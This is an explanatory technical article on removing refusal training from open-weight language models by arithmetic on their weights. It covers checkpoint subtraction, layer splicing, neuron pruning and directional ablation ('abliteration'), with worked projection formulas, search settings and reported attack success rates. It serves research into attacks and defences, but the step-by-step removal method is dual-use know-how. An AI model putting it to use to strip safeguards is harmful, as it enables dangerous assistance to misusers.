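# Removing safety training from open-weight models by arithmetic on their weights

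## What does it mean to tamper with a model without gradients or training data?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Before release, most developers train such a model to refuse requests for dangerous help. This training changes the weights, so anyone who has them can try to undo it. Early attempts used fine-tuning attacks, which train the model further, usually on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. Weight arithmetic changes the weights without further training, by adding, subtracting, copying, zeroing or projecting them.

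*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, so both routes count. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives changes to the weights. Research on tamper resistance has mostly studied resistance to fine-tuning, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), although pruning, low-rank edits and model merging can also damage safety.

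### Where refusal comes from

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, and developers often publish several for the same model. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces the base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Post-training then produces the aligned model, which is the one most people use. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) write in *Localizing Safety Alignment* that pretraining supplies broad capabilities, while post-training largely shapes whether and when the model refuses. Post-training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests.

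The developer of the OLMo models publishes checkpoints from intermediate training stages, so researchers can see when refusal appears. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, put 60 harmful requests to five checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. The base model refused few of them. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it refused nearly all, and so did the three later checkpoints. This suggests that refusal appeared after pretraining in this model. The comparison covers only one small model, and it cannot show whether the data or the training method caused the change, because the stages differ in both.

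Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already hold a good deal of harmful knowledge, and that fine-tuning attacks often just remove the refusals that keep a model from sharing it. An attacker who has nothing new to teach the model may therefore not need to train it.

### Forward passes and gradient steps

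A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, the start of that token's residual stream. Every layer then reads the stream and adds to it twice, once from its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once from its MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

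x′ = x + Attn(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

If a stream held only two numbers, (2, 1), and attention added (0.5, −1), the stream would become (2.5, 0). If the MLP then added (−0.5, 2), the next layer would receive (2, 2). Real streams hold thousands of numbers, but attention and the MLP add to them in the same way.

Only a few kinds of matrix write to the residual stream. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) lists the embedding matrix, which starts the stream, and each layer's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection. Some older designs also have a matrix for token positions. Editing these matrices controls what can enter the stream, and directional ablation projects the refusal direction out of each of them.

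A forward pass leaves the weights as they were. A gradient step changes them. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the answer the trainer wants, and a backward pass through the network computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The update is

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for a small step size. With a weight of 0.80, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. A fine-tuning attack repeats this many times, and it needs example answers, since without them there is no loss to reduce.

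### Edits that need only a second checkpoint

Suppose an attacker has a safety-trained checkpoint and a matching one without that training. Subtracting the second from the first, weight by weight, gives the safety vector. *LSSF* (2026), a method for repairing damaged models, adds the same vector back: θ_safe = θ_unsafe + δ_safe. If one weight is 0.50 in the unsafe checkpoint and 0.80 in the safe one, the safety vector holds 0.30 at that position, and subtracting half of it from the safe weight leaves 0.65. The attacker can do this for billions of weights without running the model on any prompt.

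The idea of subtracting a behaviour comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Although the subtraction itself needed no data, training the toxic model did. Likewise, an attack on refusal needs no data only if someone else has already published the second checkpoint, as developers do when they release a base model alongside its aligned version.

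Averaging two checkpoints is a milder form of the same thing, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an ordinary way to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers mixed each of two aligned models with its public base model, and scores on a test of toxic text got worse until they settled near the base models' level. The paper argues that this adds no new risk because the base model is already public and sets a "Safety Floor". The argument looks fair for hazardous knowledge, where scores barely moved. It is weaker on convenience, since a mixture that still follows instructions may be more useful to a misuser than a base model that only continues text.

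Splicing copies layers, blocks or neurons from one checkpoint into another of the same architecture. It is also used for purposes unrelated to safety. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied whole layers from a reasoning-trained model into a matching instruction-tuned one, with no further training. Zong and colleagues copied weights from aligned models into unaligned ones to find out which parts are responsible for refusal, whereas an attacker would copy weights from an unaligned model into an aligned one.

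### Edits that need prompts

An attacker with only one checkpoint has no second set of weights to subtract, so they have to find refusal by watching the model run. Directional ablation does this with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each, recorded the residual stream during forward passes, and subtracted one set's average from the other's to get candidate refusal directions. They used another 32 of each to choose among the candidates. The prompts needed no answers and no labels other than harmful or harmless. The edit is popularly called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) traces the name to a developer known as FailSpy.

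Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of tampering with a 70-billion-parameter model this way at under $5. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that it takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that abliterated copies of essentially every popular model appear within days of the model's release.

Neuron pruning has similar requirements. The attacker runs forward passes on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the neurons (individual units inside a layer) that behave differently on the two, and sets their weights to zero. *TwinBreak* (2025) assumes that attackers have full access to the weights but not the original training data, so they must produce their own prompts.

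Only checkpoint subtraction and whole-layer splicing need no data at all. Directional ablation and neuron pruning need just a few hundred questions, which public collections already supply.

### What a search adds

Each of these edits has settings, such as which layers to change and how strongly. An attacker can guess them, but finding good ones takes test prompts and a judge, which is a person or program that reads the model's answers and decides whether it complied.

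How much the search matters depends on the model. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of layer and strength on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that carried a defence against fine-tuning. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, one randomly chosen setting worked 4% of the time. One setting chosen beforehand on validation prompts worked 84% of the time, and the full search reached 96%. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ran 100 trials per search and scored each on 100 harmful prompts. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search for a direction-based edit still took only 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

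Splicing is no longer data-free if the attacker wants to find the best blocks, because that needs test prompts. Zong and colleagues added aligned MLP blocks to a base model one at a time, at each step keeping the block that raised refusal most. With seven blocks, this meant testing 28 hybrids (7 + 6 + 5 and so on) on up to 30 prompts each, and they inspected the answers by hand.

| Method | Second checkpoint | Prompts | Forward passes | Gradients | Search |
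|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint subtraction or mixing | Yes | None | None | None | Optional, for strength |
| Whole-layer splicing | Yes | None | None | None | Optional, for the choice of layers |
| Directional ablation | No | A few hundred, without answers | Yes | None | Usual, for layer and strength |
| Neuron pruning from activations | No | A few hundred, without answers | Yes | None | Usual, for how much to prune |
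| *Boundary:* edits located with gradients | Varies | Yes | Yes | To choose the weights | Usual |
| *Boundary:* edits fitted matrix by matrix | No | A few hundred, without answers | Yes | Within each matrix | Usual |
| *Boundary:* prefilling (weights unchanged) | No | None | Only to generate the answer | None | Optional, for the wording |
| *For comparison:* fine-tuning attack | No | Yes, usually with harmful answers | Yes | Through the whole network | Usual, for training settings |

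The entries under "Search" carry their own bill of test prompts, forward passes and judging, on top of what the other columns list.

Four methods are borderline cases. LED-Merging, a technique for combining models safely, uses gradients to locate important neurons, so it requires backward passes even though the final edit is arithmetic. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which Young compared with direction-based edits, fits an update to each targeted matrix by numerical optimisation, a small-scale form of training that never runs through the whole network. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. An attacker can also remove the refusal direction from the residual stream while the model runs, as in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), without changing the files on disk. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* groups prefilling and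 this runtime removal under "training-free tampering". Neither is weight arithmetic, though Arditi and colleagues show that removing the direction throughout the running model has the same effect as projecting it out of the weights.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model complied with, according to a judge. Arditi and colleagues tested an edited Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set and reported a rate of 79.2%, or 126 requests. The unedited model's rate was 7.0%. Few aligned models refuse every harmful request, so the edited model's rate should be reported alongside the unedited model's.

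Small choices in the set-up can change the score a lot. An edited Llama-2 model of the same size scored 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 79.9% without it. An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher score is the relevant one. Kuo and colleagues count a request as broken if any of their settings breaks it. This measure suits a patient attacker who keeps many edited copies, but it overstates what any single copy will do.

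Studies also differ in how they judge a model's answers. Some search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", while others ask a second language model for a yes or no. Young found that the two methods agreed on average but differed by about seven percentage points on a typical model. A yes or no also doesn't measure the quality of an answer, and a damaged model may agree to help but produce nonsense. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a graded score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the answer is, and they exclude attacks that lower a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth.

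### Why hosted models are less exposed

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. Customers send text and get text back, so they can't edit the model's weight matrices or record its residual stream. Arditi and colleagues say the obvious limitation of their method is that it requires access to the weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which makes fine-tuning attacks possible, but the provider runs the training and can inspect the data. Prompt-based jailbreaks also remain possible.

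Hosting also lets the provider limit harm after release. Casper and colleagues list input and output filters, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and the ability to patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because other people have their own copies. Filters shipped with open weights help honest users, but anyone else can switch them off.

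The protection lasts as long as the weights stay private. Labunets considers insiders and theft realistic ways to obtain them, and a stolen checkpoint is as easy to edit as a published one.

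## How does removing a refusal direction from the weights work?

Directional ablation starts from a comparison of averages. In a chat model, the last tokens before the answer come from the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's. By the time the model processes them it has read the whole request, and it has not yet written a word of its reply. At these tokens, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the residual stream's average over harmless prompts from its average over harmful ones:

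d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result, d, is the difference in means. Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length one that points in the same direction. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, which averaged (4, 6) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8).

Each pair of layer and template token gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most on a separate set of harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, adding the candidate also had to make the model refuse, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The edit uses this one r throughout the model, although it came from a single layer.

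### From the stream to the weights

To find how far a stream x extends along r, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the number rᵀx. For the harmful average this is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and for the harmless average it is 2.2. Ablation subtracts that much of r from the stream:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

The harmful average (4, 6) becomes (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r. The harmless average (1, 2) becomes the same point. At the layer and token used to compute r, the two averages always differ only along r, so removing r makes them identical.

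An attacker could do this while the model runs, but would have to intervene after every addition to the stream. It is more convenient to change each matrix W that writes to the stream:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Let r be (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then rᵀW is (2, 3), which gives the component of each column of W along r. Multiplying r by each of these numbers gives the columns of a matrix with the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting this matrix from W leaves W′, with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). Since rᵀW′ = (0, 0), the output of W′ has no component along r for any input.

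The two procedures give the same result. Take a stream s with nothing along r, and let a layer add Wt to it, where t is whatever the attention heads or the MLP have just computed. Ablating the sum gives

(s + Wt) − r rᵀ(s + Wt) = s + (W − r rᵀW)t = s + W′t

because rᵀs is zero. With s = (0.8, −0.6) and t = (3, 1), the original matrix adds (7, 6) and the stream becomes (7.8, 5.4). Its component along r is 9, and removing that leaves (2.4, −1.8). The edited matrix adds (1.6, −1.2) instead, which leads straight to (2.4, −1.8). An edited embedding matrix starts the stream with nothing along r, so the argument carries over from each addition to the next until the end of the model. Some layers also add a constant vector, called a bias, and this needs the same projection.

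Each matrix keeps its shape, so the edited model runs at the same speed as before on ordinary software. The edit removes one of W's two output dimensions in the toy case, but only one of 4,096 in a stream of 4,096 numbers, which helps explain why most other abilities survive.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* states three assumptions behind this derivation: the attacker can list every matrix that writes to the stream, the outputs all add into a single stream, and one direction is enough to carry refusal. If the attacker misses a matrix, that matrix can still write r to the stream without raising an error. The paper describes a 320-billion-parameter model where the usual procedure misses most of these matrices. Only experiments can show whether one direction is enough.

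Papers differ on which side of W they multiply by r rᵀ. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) writes the ablation as x − x r rᵀ because it lays out each token's stream as a row, and the matching weight edit is W − W r rᵀ. This is the same operation transposed, but mixing the two layouts breaks it. Applied to the toy W above, W − W r rᵀ gives the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and rᵀ times that matrix is (−0.16, 0.12) instead of zero. The edit has removed r from the matrix's input, but the matrix can still write along r.

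*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) adds a strength factor α: W′ = W − α r rᵀW. Setting α = 1 gives the full projection, while α = 0.5 halves the toy matrix's output along r.

Developers can also use the projection to make a model more helpful. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses it to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, and notes that the change can be made directly in the weights, with no extra computation when the model runs.

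### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to each model as released and again with r removed at every layer and token. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and used a safety classifier to identify unsafe content. In all 13 models, refusals fell and unsafe answers rose.

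They also ran the test in reverse. When they added the difference in means to the stream at one layer, x′ = x + d, the models began to refuse instructions from a set of 100 harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. A single addition is enough because the stream carries it forward, but ablation has to cover every layer because later layers can write r again.

The two tests are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Removing the direction might stop refusals simply by damaging the model, and adding it might only show that a large change in an unusual direction makes a model cautious. Together, the results make it hard to deny that the direction has something to do with refusal. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* later reported, as a control, that removing a random direction at right angles to r left refusal unchanged.

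For the weight edit itself, Arditi and colleagues reported these attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 78.0% | 79.2% |

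The system prompt made a large difference only for Llama 2, whose default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful answers. The edited model probably still follows that instruction even though it no longer tends to refuse on its own. On the two smaller Qwen models, the edit did about as well as GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of characters to append to each request. GCG reached 79.5% and 83.5%, but it needs a new search for every request, while the weight edit is done once.

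The edit had little effect on standard test scores, except on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model of each family before and after the edit. Changes ranged from a 1.4-point loss to a 0.1-point gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from a 0.7-point loss to a 1.5-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a model's caution and accuracy are hard to separate.

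These models are now old, but Young's 2026 comparison of newer models with their predecessors found that the edit has not become uniformly harder. That finding may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. In an ordinary chat model, whether to refuse has to be settled between the prompt and the first word of the answer, which is where the difference in means is measured. In a reasoning model, it can be settled later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled several chains of thought per prompt from four such models. The outcome varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed, so the reasoning itself influenced whether the model refused.

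They then computed refusal directions from the end of the prompt or from the whole chain of thought. Removing these directions increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. This is mildly encouraging for defenders because it suggests that refusal is more closely tied to other abilities in these models, so attackers who remove it do more damage to those abilities.

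### What later variants correct

Plain ablation sets the component along r to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special meaning. In the toy example, harmless prompts average 2.2 along r, so a value of zero may be one that the model never meets in ordinary use. Their correction removes the component and then puts back the harmless average:

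x′ = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀμ_harmless

The harmful average (4, 6) now moves to (1, 2), the harmless average. The function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and its last term is the constant. Adding a chosen multiple of d can then turn refusal back on.

Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models, intervening at one middle layer while the model ran. The offset mattered most for an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce strings of numbers and fragments, while ablation with the offset produced coherent text. From the activations, they concluded that plain ablation was too strong for this model, though not for Llama 2. A model that breaks down after ablation is therefore not showing a defender that its safety training is robust, since an attacker may need only a small correction.

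The projection also shrinks the weights. Every column of W loses its part along r, so the matrix adds less to the residual stream, which can harm abilities unrelated to refusal. Young's 2025 comparison describes a norm-preserving version, which separates each row of weights into a length and a direction, edits the direction, and restores the length.

"Row" here must mean the weights that one input uses to write to the stream, which form a column in the layout above. The first column of the toy W is (2, 1), with length 2.24. After the projection it is (0.8, −0.6), with length 1, and multiplying it by 2.24 restores the length without adding back any component along r. Rescaling the rows of W′ to their old lengths instead would change rᵀW′ to (−0.84, 0.84), partly undoing the edit. Young also describes a version that first removes from r its component along the average harmless activation, so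 that the edit disturbs ordinary requests less.

Piras and colleagues question whether one average can represent all harmful prompts. They use a self-organising map, a grid of points called neurons that spread themselves over a cloud of data. At each step the method picks a harmful prompt's activation x at random, and the nearest neuron w moves a small fraction α of the way towards it:

w ← w + α(x − w)

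The nearest neuron's neighbours on the grid also move, but less. After many steps the neurons are in different parts of the cloud, and subtracting the harmless average from each gives a set of refusal directions. Piras and colleagues prove that a map with a single neuron ends up close to the ordinary average, so the difference in means is a special case of their method.

They used 16 neurons and searched for the two to seven directions that worked best when removed together. They report that this beat both removing the single direction and specialised jailbreak methods on eight models, including one with a defence against such attacks. The search takes much more computation, with up to 512 trials, and some of the advantage may come from the search rather than the geometry.

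*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) goes beyond averages. Harmful and harmless activations may also differ in their covariance, meaning how widely they spread and which numbers in the stream vary together. Optimal transport looks for the map that turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), that map has the form

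T(x) = Ax + b

where A reshapes the covariance and b lines up the averages. Along r alone, suppose harmful prompts average 7.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones average 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The map halves each prompt's distance from the harmful average and re-centres it on the harmless one. A harmful prompt at 9.2 moves to 3.2, and one at 5.2 moves to 1.2. Plain ablation would send both to 0, and the affine correction would send both to 2.2. Optimal transport makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones in their spread as well as their average, so the later layers have less to tell them apart by.

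### Is there only one direction?

The 2024 experiment showed that removing one direction was enough to suppress most refusals in those models, but not that only one such direction exists. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others by training r with gradients while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their loss favored directions whose removal made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition made it refuse harmless requests. The final edit is still a projection, but using gradients to find r makes the method a borderline case of weight arithmetic.

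Ablating directions trained in this way suppressed refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it damaged the models less. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA before editing, 52.8 with the difference in means removed, and 56.7 with the trained direction removed. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was on average 40% smaller with the trained direction. The difference in means is evidently not the best direction available, so a defender who uses it to measure how much the attack damages a model will overestimate the damage.

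Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for regions of directions, which they call concept cones. A cone has basis vectors at right angles to one another and contains every linear combination of them with no negative coefficients. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) lies in the cone and (−0.6, 0.8) does not. They trained the basis so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and tested it by removing 256 directions drawn at random from the cone, one at a time.

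Every model tested had working cones of up to five dimensions. The worst directions in a cone became weaker as dimensions were added, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones. Larger models may have room for more directions because their residual stream is wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version).

By definition, removing any single direction in a refusal cone is supposed to suppress refusal. A five-dimensional cone therefore gives an attacker more directions to choose from, not more protection to overcome. Extra dimensions would protect the model if refusal survived the removal of any one direction.

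There is also some evidence of redundancy. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions early in the model also weakened the other in later layers, which can happen because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore trained directions under a stricter condition, that removing one must leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, each of which suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, though the effect declined as they added more.

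In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing several of these independent directions worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is the best evidence in the paper that refusal has separate parts. But it comes from one small model, and the target answers used in training came from models edited with the difference in means, which may have biased the new directions towards the same mechanism.

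In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a human being. The directions were partly aligned. In the Gemma model they examined, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

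Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, with one producing legal warnings and another producing short expressions of confusion. In the main results, the directions were added so strongly that Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, and differences between directions are hard to see when nearly every request is refused. Joad and colleagues also tried adding the directions less strongly and report the same trade-off, with the non-safety directions taking effect slightly more gradually.

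Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On a pool of requests that each model had originally refused, removing a single direction reversed between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals in Qwen, and at most 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma. The single-direction figures need some caution because Joad and colleagues also write that removing the main safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals it reversed in Gemma.

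To explain the pattern, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and many less common ones tied to a particular topic or style. Each of the 11 directions would then be a different mixture of the core features and some of the less common ones.

This makes the two papers easier to reconcile, because a space can contain many directions that affect refusal while most of them work through the same few features. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* adds that finding several directions in a model does not show that removing several will remove more refusal. Teaching a model to refuse in many styles is unlikely to help defenders much if all the styles share the same core features. Joad and colleagues' results also suggest testing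 a defence against directions computed from a broad mixture of prompts, because a narrow set can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### Does the direction carry refusal or harmfulness?

Harmful prompts have harmful content, and the model is also about to refuse them, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two along different directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens that follow it.

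*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding the harmfulness direction to the residual stream can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing how the model classes the instruction. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classes as harmless, which may account for some over-refusal.

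Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness. They used that representation to detect harmful instructions, and their detector, Latent Guard, performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with eight billion parameters. A company that hosts modified models could run such a detector, but someone running the model at home would have no reason to.

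The robustness result concerns fine-tuning attacks. Directional ablation removes r at every token, including the instruction tokens that carry the harmfulness signal, so a defender would need to test the detector against ablation separately. *HARC* (2026) instead trains the model so that the two directions depend on each other.

If r mixes topic, harmfulness and refusal, a cleaner comparison should give a better direction. The usual harmless prompts are about subjects such as cooking and travel, so subtracting them leaves a lot of topic information in r. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* tested whether matching topics would help, using a Qwen model with two billion parameters. For example, it compared requests for hacking help with questions about defending a network.

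With ordinary harmless prompts, editing any one of six layers ended refusal on all ten test requests, but with matched prompts, a cleaner comparison, the model still refused at least nine of the ten at every layer and strength tested.

The paper attributes this to size, because the matched difference was about ten times smaller than the unmatched one. But the method divides the difference by its length, so this explanation makes sense only if the software skipped that step. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Recognising a harmful subject could help to trigger refusal, in which case matching the subjects subtracts part of the trigger. The experiment used one small model and ten test requests, which is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

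Even so, a careful evaluator testing a defence might well match the topics of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones, fail to find a working direction, and wrongly conclude that the model resists the attack. An attacker using a general list of harmless prompts would find a working direction.

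## What happens when one checkpoint is subtracted from another?

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from one set of values to another. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, the 2022 paper that reduced toxic output from GPT-2, called the difference between the two sets a task vector. Adding a task vector to a model tends to strengthen whatever behaviour the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it tends to weaken that behaviour. The safety vector is the task vector that leads from a base model to its aligned version:

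τ = θ_aligned − θ_base

An attacker subtracts some multiple λ of this vector from the weights θ of the model they want to change:

θ′ = θ − λτ

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 in the aligned model, so τ is 0.20 at that position. Subtracting all of τ from the aligned model (λ = 1) returns that weight to 0.50. The same happens at every position, so the result is exactly the base model. The attacker gains nothing, because they already needed the base model to compute τ.

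A smaller λ may be more useful. For the aligned model, the formula rearranges to

θ_aligned − λτ = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_base

so partial subtraction is the same thing as a weighted average of the two checkpoints, and experiments on averaging are also evidence about subtraction.

The edit also applies to models that someone has trained further. Suppose a company fine-tunes the aligned model on its own documents and the weight rises to 0.85. Subtracting τ gives 0.65, which is the base model's 0.50 plus the 0.15 that the company's training added. In general, a fine-tuned model is θ_base + τ + δ, where δ is what it learned after alignment, and subtracting τ leaves θ_base + δ. Nobody has published that model, so in this case the attacker gets something new. Whether δ still works without τ has to be tested, because the model learned δ with τ in place and networks are not linear. Developers already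 use the opposite operation. Param∆, a method described in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, adds an instruction-tuning vector to a newer version of the base model to avoid repeating the post-training.

Subtraction compares weights position by position, so each position has to play the same role in both checkpoints. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. But if their incoming weights were 0.3 and 0.9, subtracting the original version from the swapped one gives 0.6 and −0.6 instead of zero. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a network with m hidden layers of n units has (n!)^m such equivalent arrangements. Fine-tuning keeps the arrangement it starts from, so the weights of a base model and its aligned version correspond by position, while those of two models trained separately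 from scratch do not, even if the architecture is the same.

### When the undefended checkpoint is public

A public twin is a published checkpoint identical to a defended model except that it lacks the defence. Call the twin's weights u and the defended model's weights d. Whatever training produced the defence, its whole effect on the weights is δ = d − u, and

d − δ = d − (d − u) = u

If u is 0.50 at some position, the result is 0.50 whether the defence moved that weight to 0.51 or to −3. The result doesn't depend on the size of δ, how the developer computed it, or how well the defended model resists fine-tuning. Even a defence that made every gradient step useless would disappear, because the subtraction takes no gradient steps. No defence stored in the weights can help against someone who has the twin. They don't even need the arithmetic, since they can run the twin directly.

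The arithmetic matters when the developer trains the defended model further, to d + ε, and releases only that version. Subtracting δ then gives u + ε, which may have the new skills without the defence. Deceptive defences, such as the one Russinovich proposes, change what a model answers once its refusals are gone. A public twin defeats these too, because it was never trained to deceive.

The result depends on whether the twin exists and has the dangerous ability. A developer who filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data creates no twin unless they also publish a model trained on the unfiltered data. Researchers often demonstrate a defence on a model that is already public, so the twin exists from the start. Their results still have value because a developer could apply the same method before a first release and keep the undefended checkpoint private, but the method protects only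 models released that way.

### What the safety vector contains

A base model differs from its aligned version by more than safety training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, point out that the usual alignment methods train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between the two models encodes both. Of the 0.20 in the toy example, perhaps 0.15 serves instruction following and 0.05 serves refusal, and subtracting τ removes both.

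The intermediate checkpoints that some developers publish may not solve this. In the small OLMo model that Labunets tested, refusal appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made a vector for the purpose by fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracting the resulting weights from the original ones. Both checkpoints follow instructions, so most of that ability cancels out. Making such a vector requires a fine-tuning attack, but anyone who receives it can use it without training.

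They used the vector to repair Llama 2 models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on five harmless datasets (instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi, plus code and mathematics problems). Adding the vector back at one fixed strength cut the share of unsafe answers across three existing safety tests from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned through small add-on matrices, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models whose weights had all been fine-tuned. A single vector for each fine-tuning method worked across all five datasets, even though the 100 compliant answers used to make it came from a model fine-tuned on the English instructions alone. This gives some reason to expect that subtracting a vector would also carry over to models fine-tuned from the same parent, but the experiment tested only addition.

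*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) also reports that a variant of its method based on task vectors lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 42.4% to 24.9% on one set of harmful requests. The full method, which also steers activations, lowered it to 11.8%.

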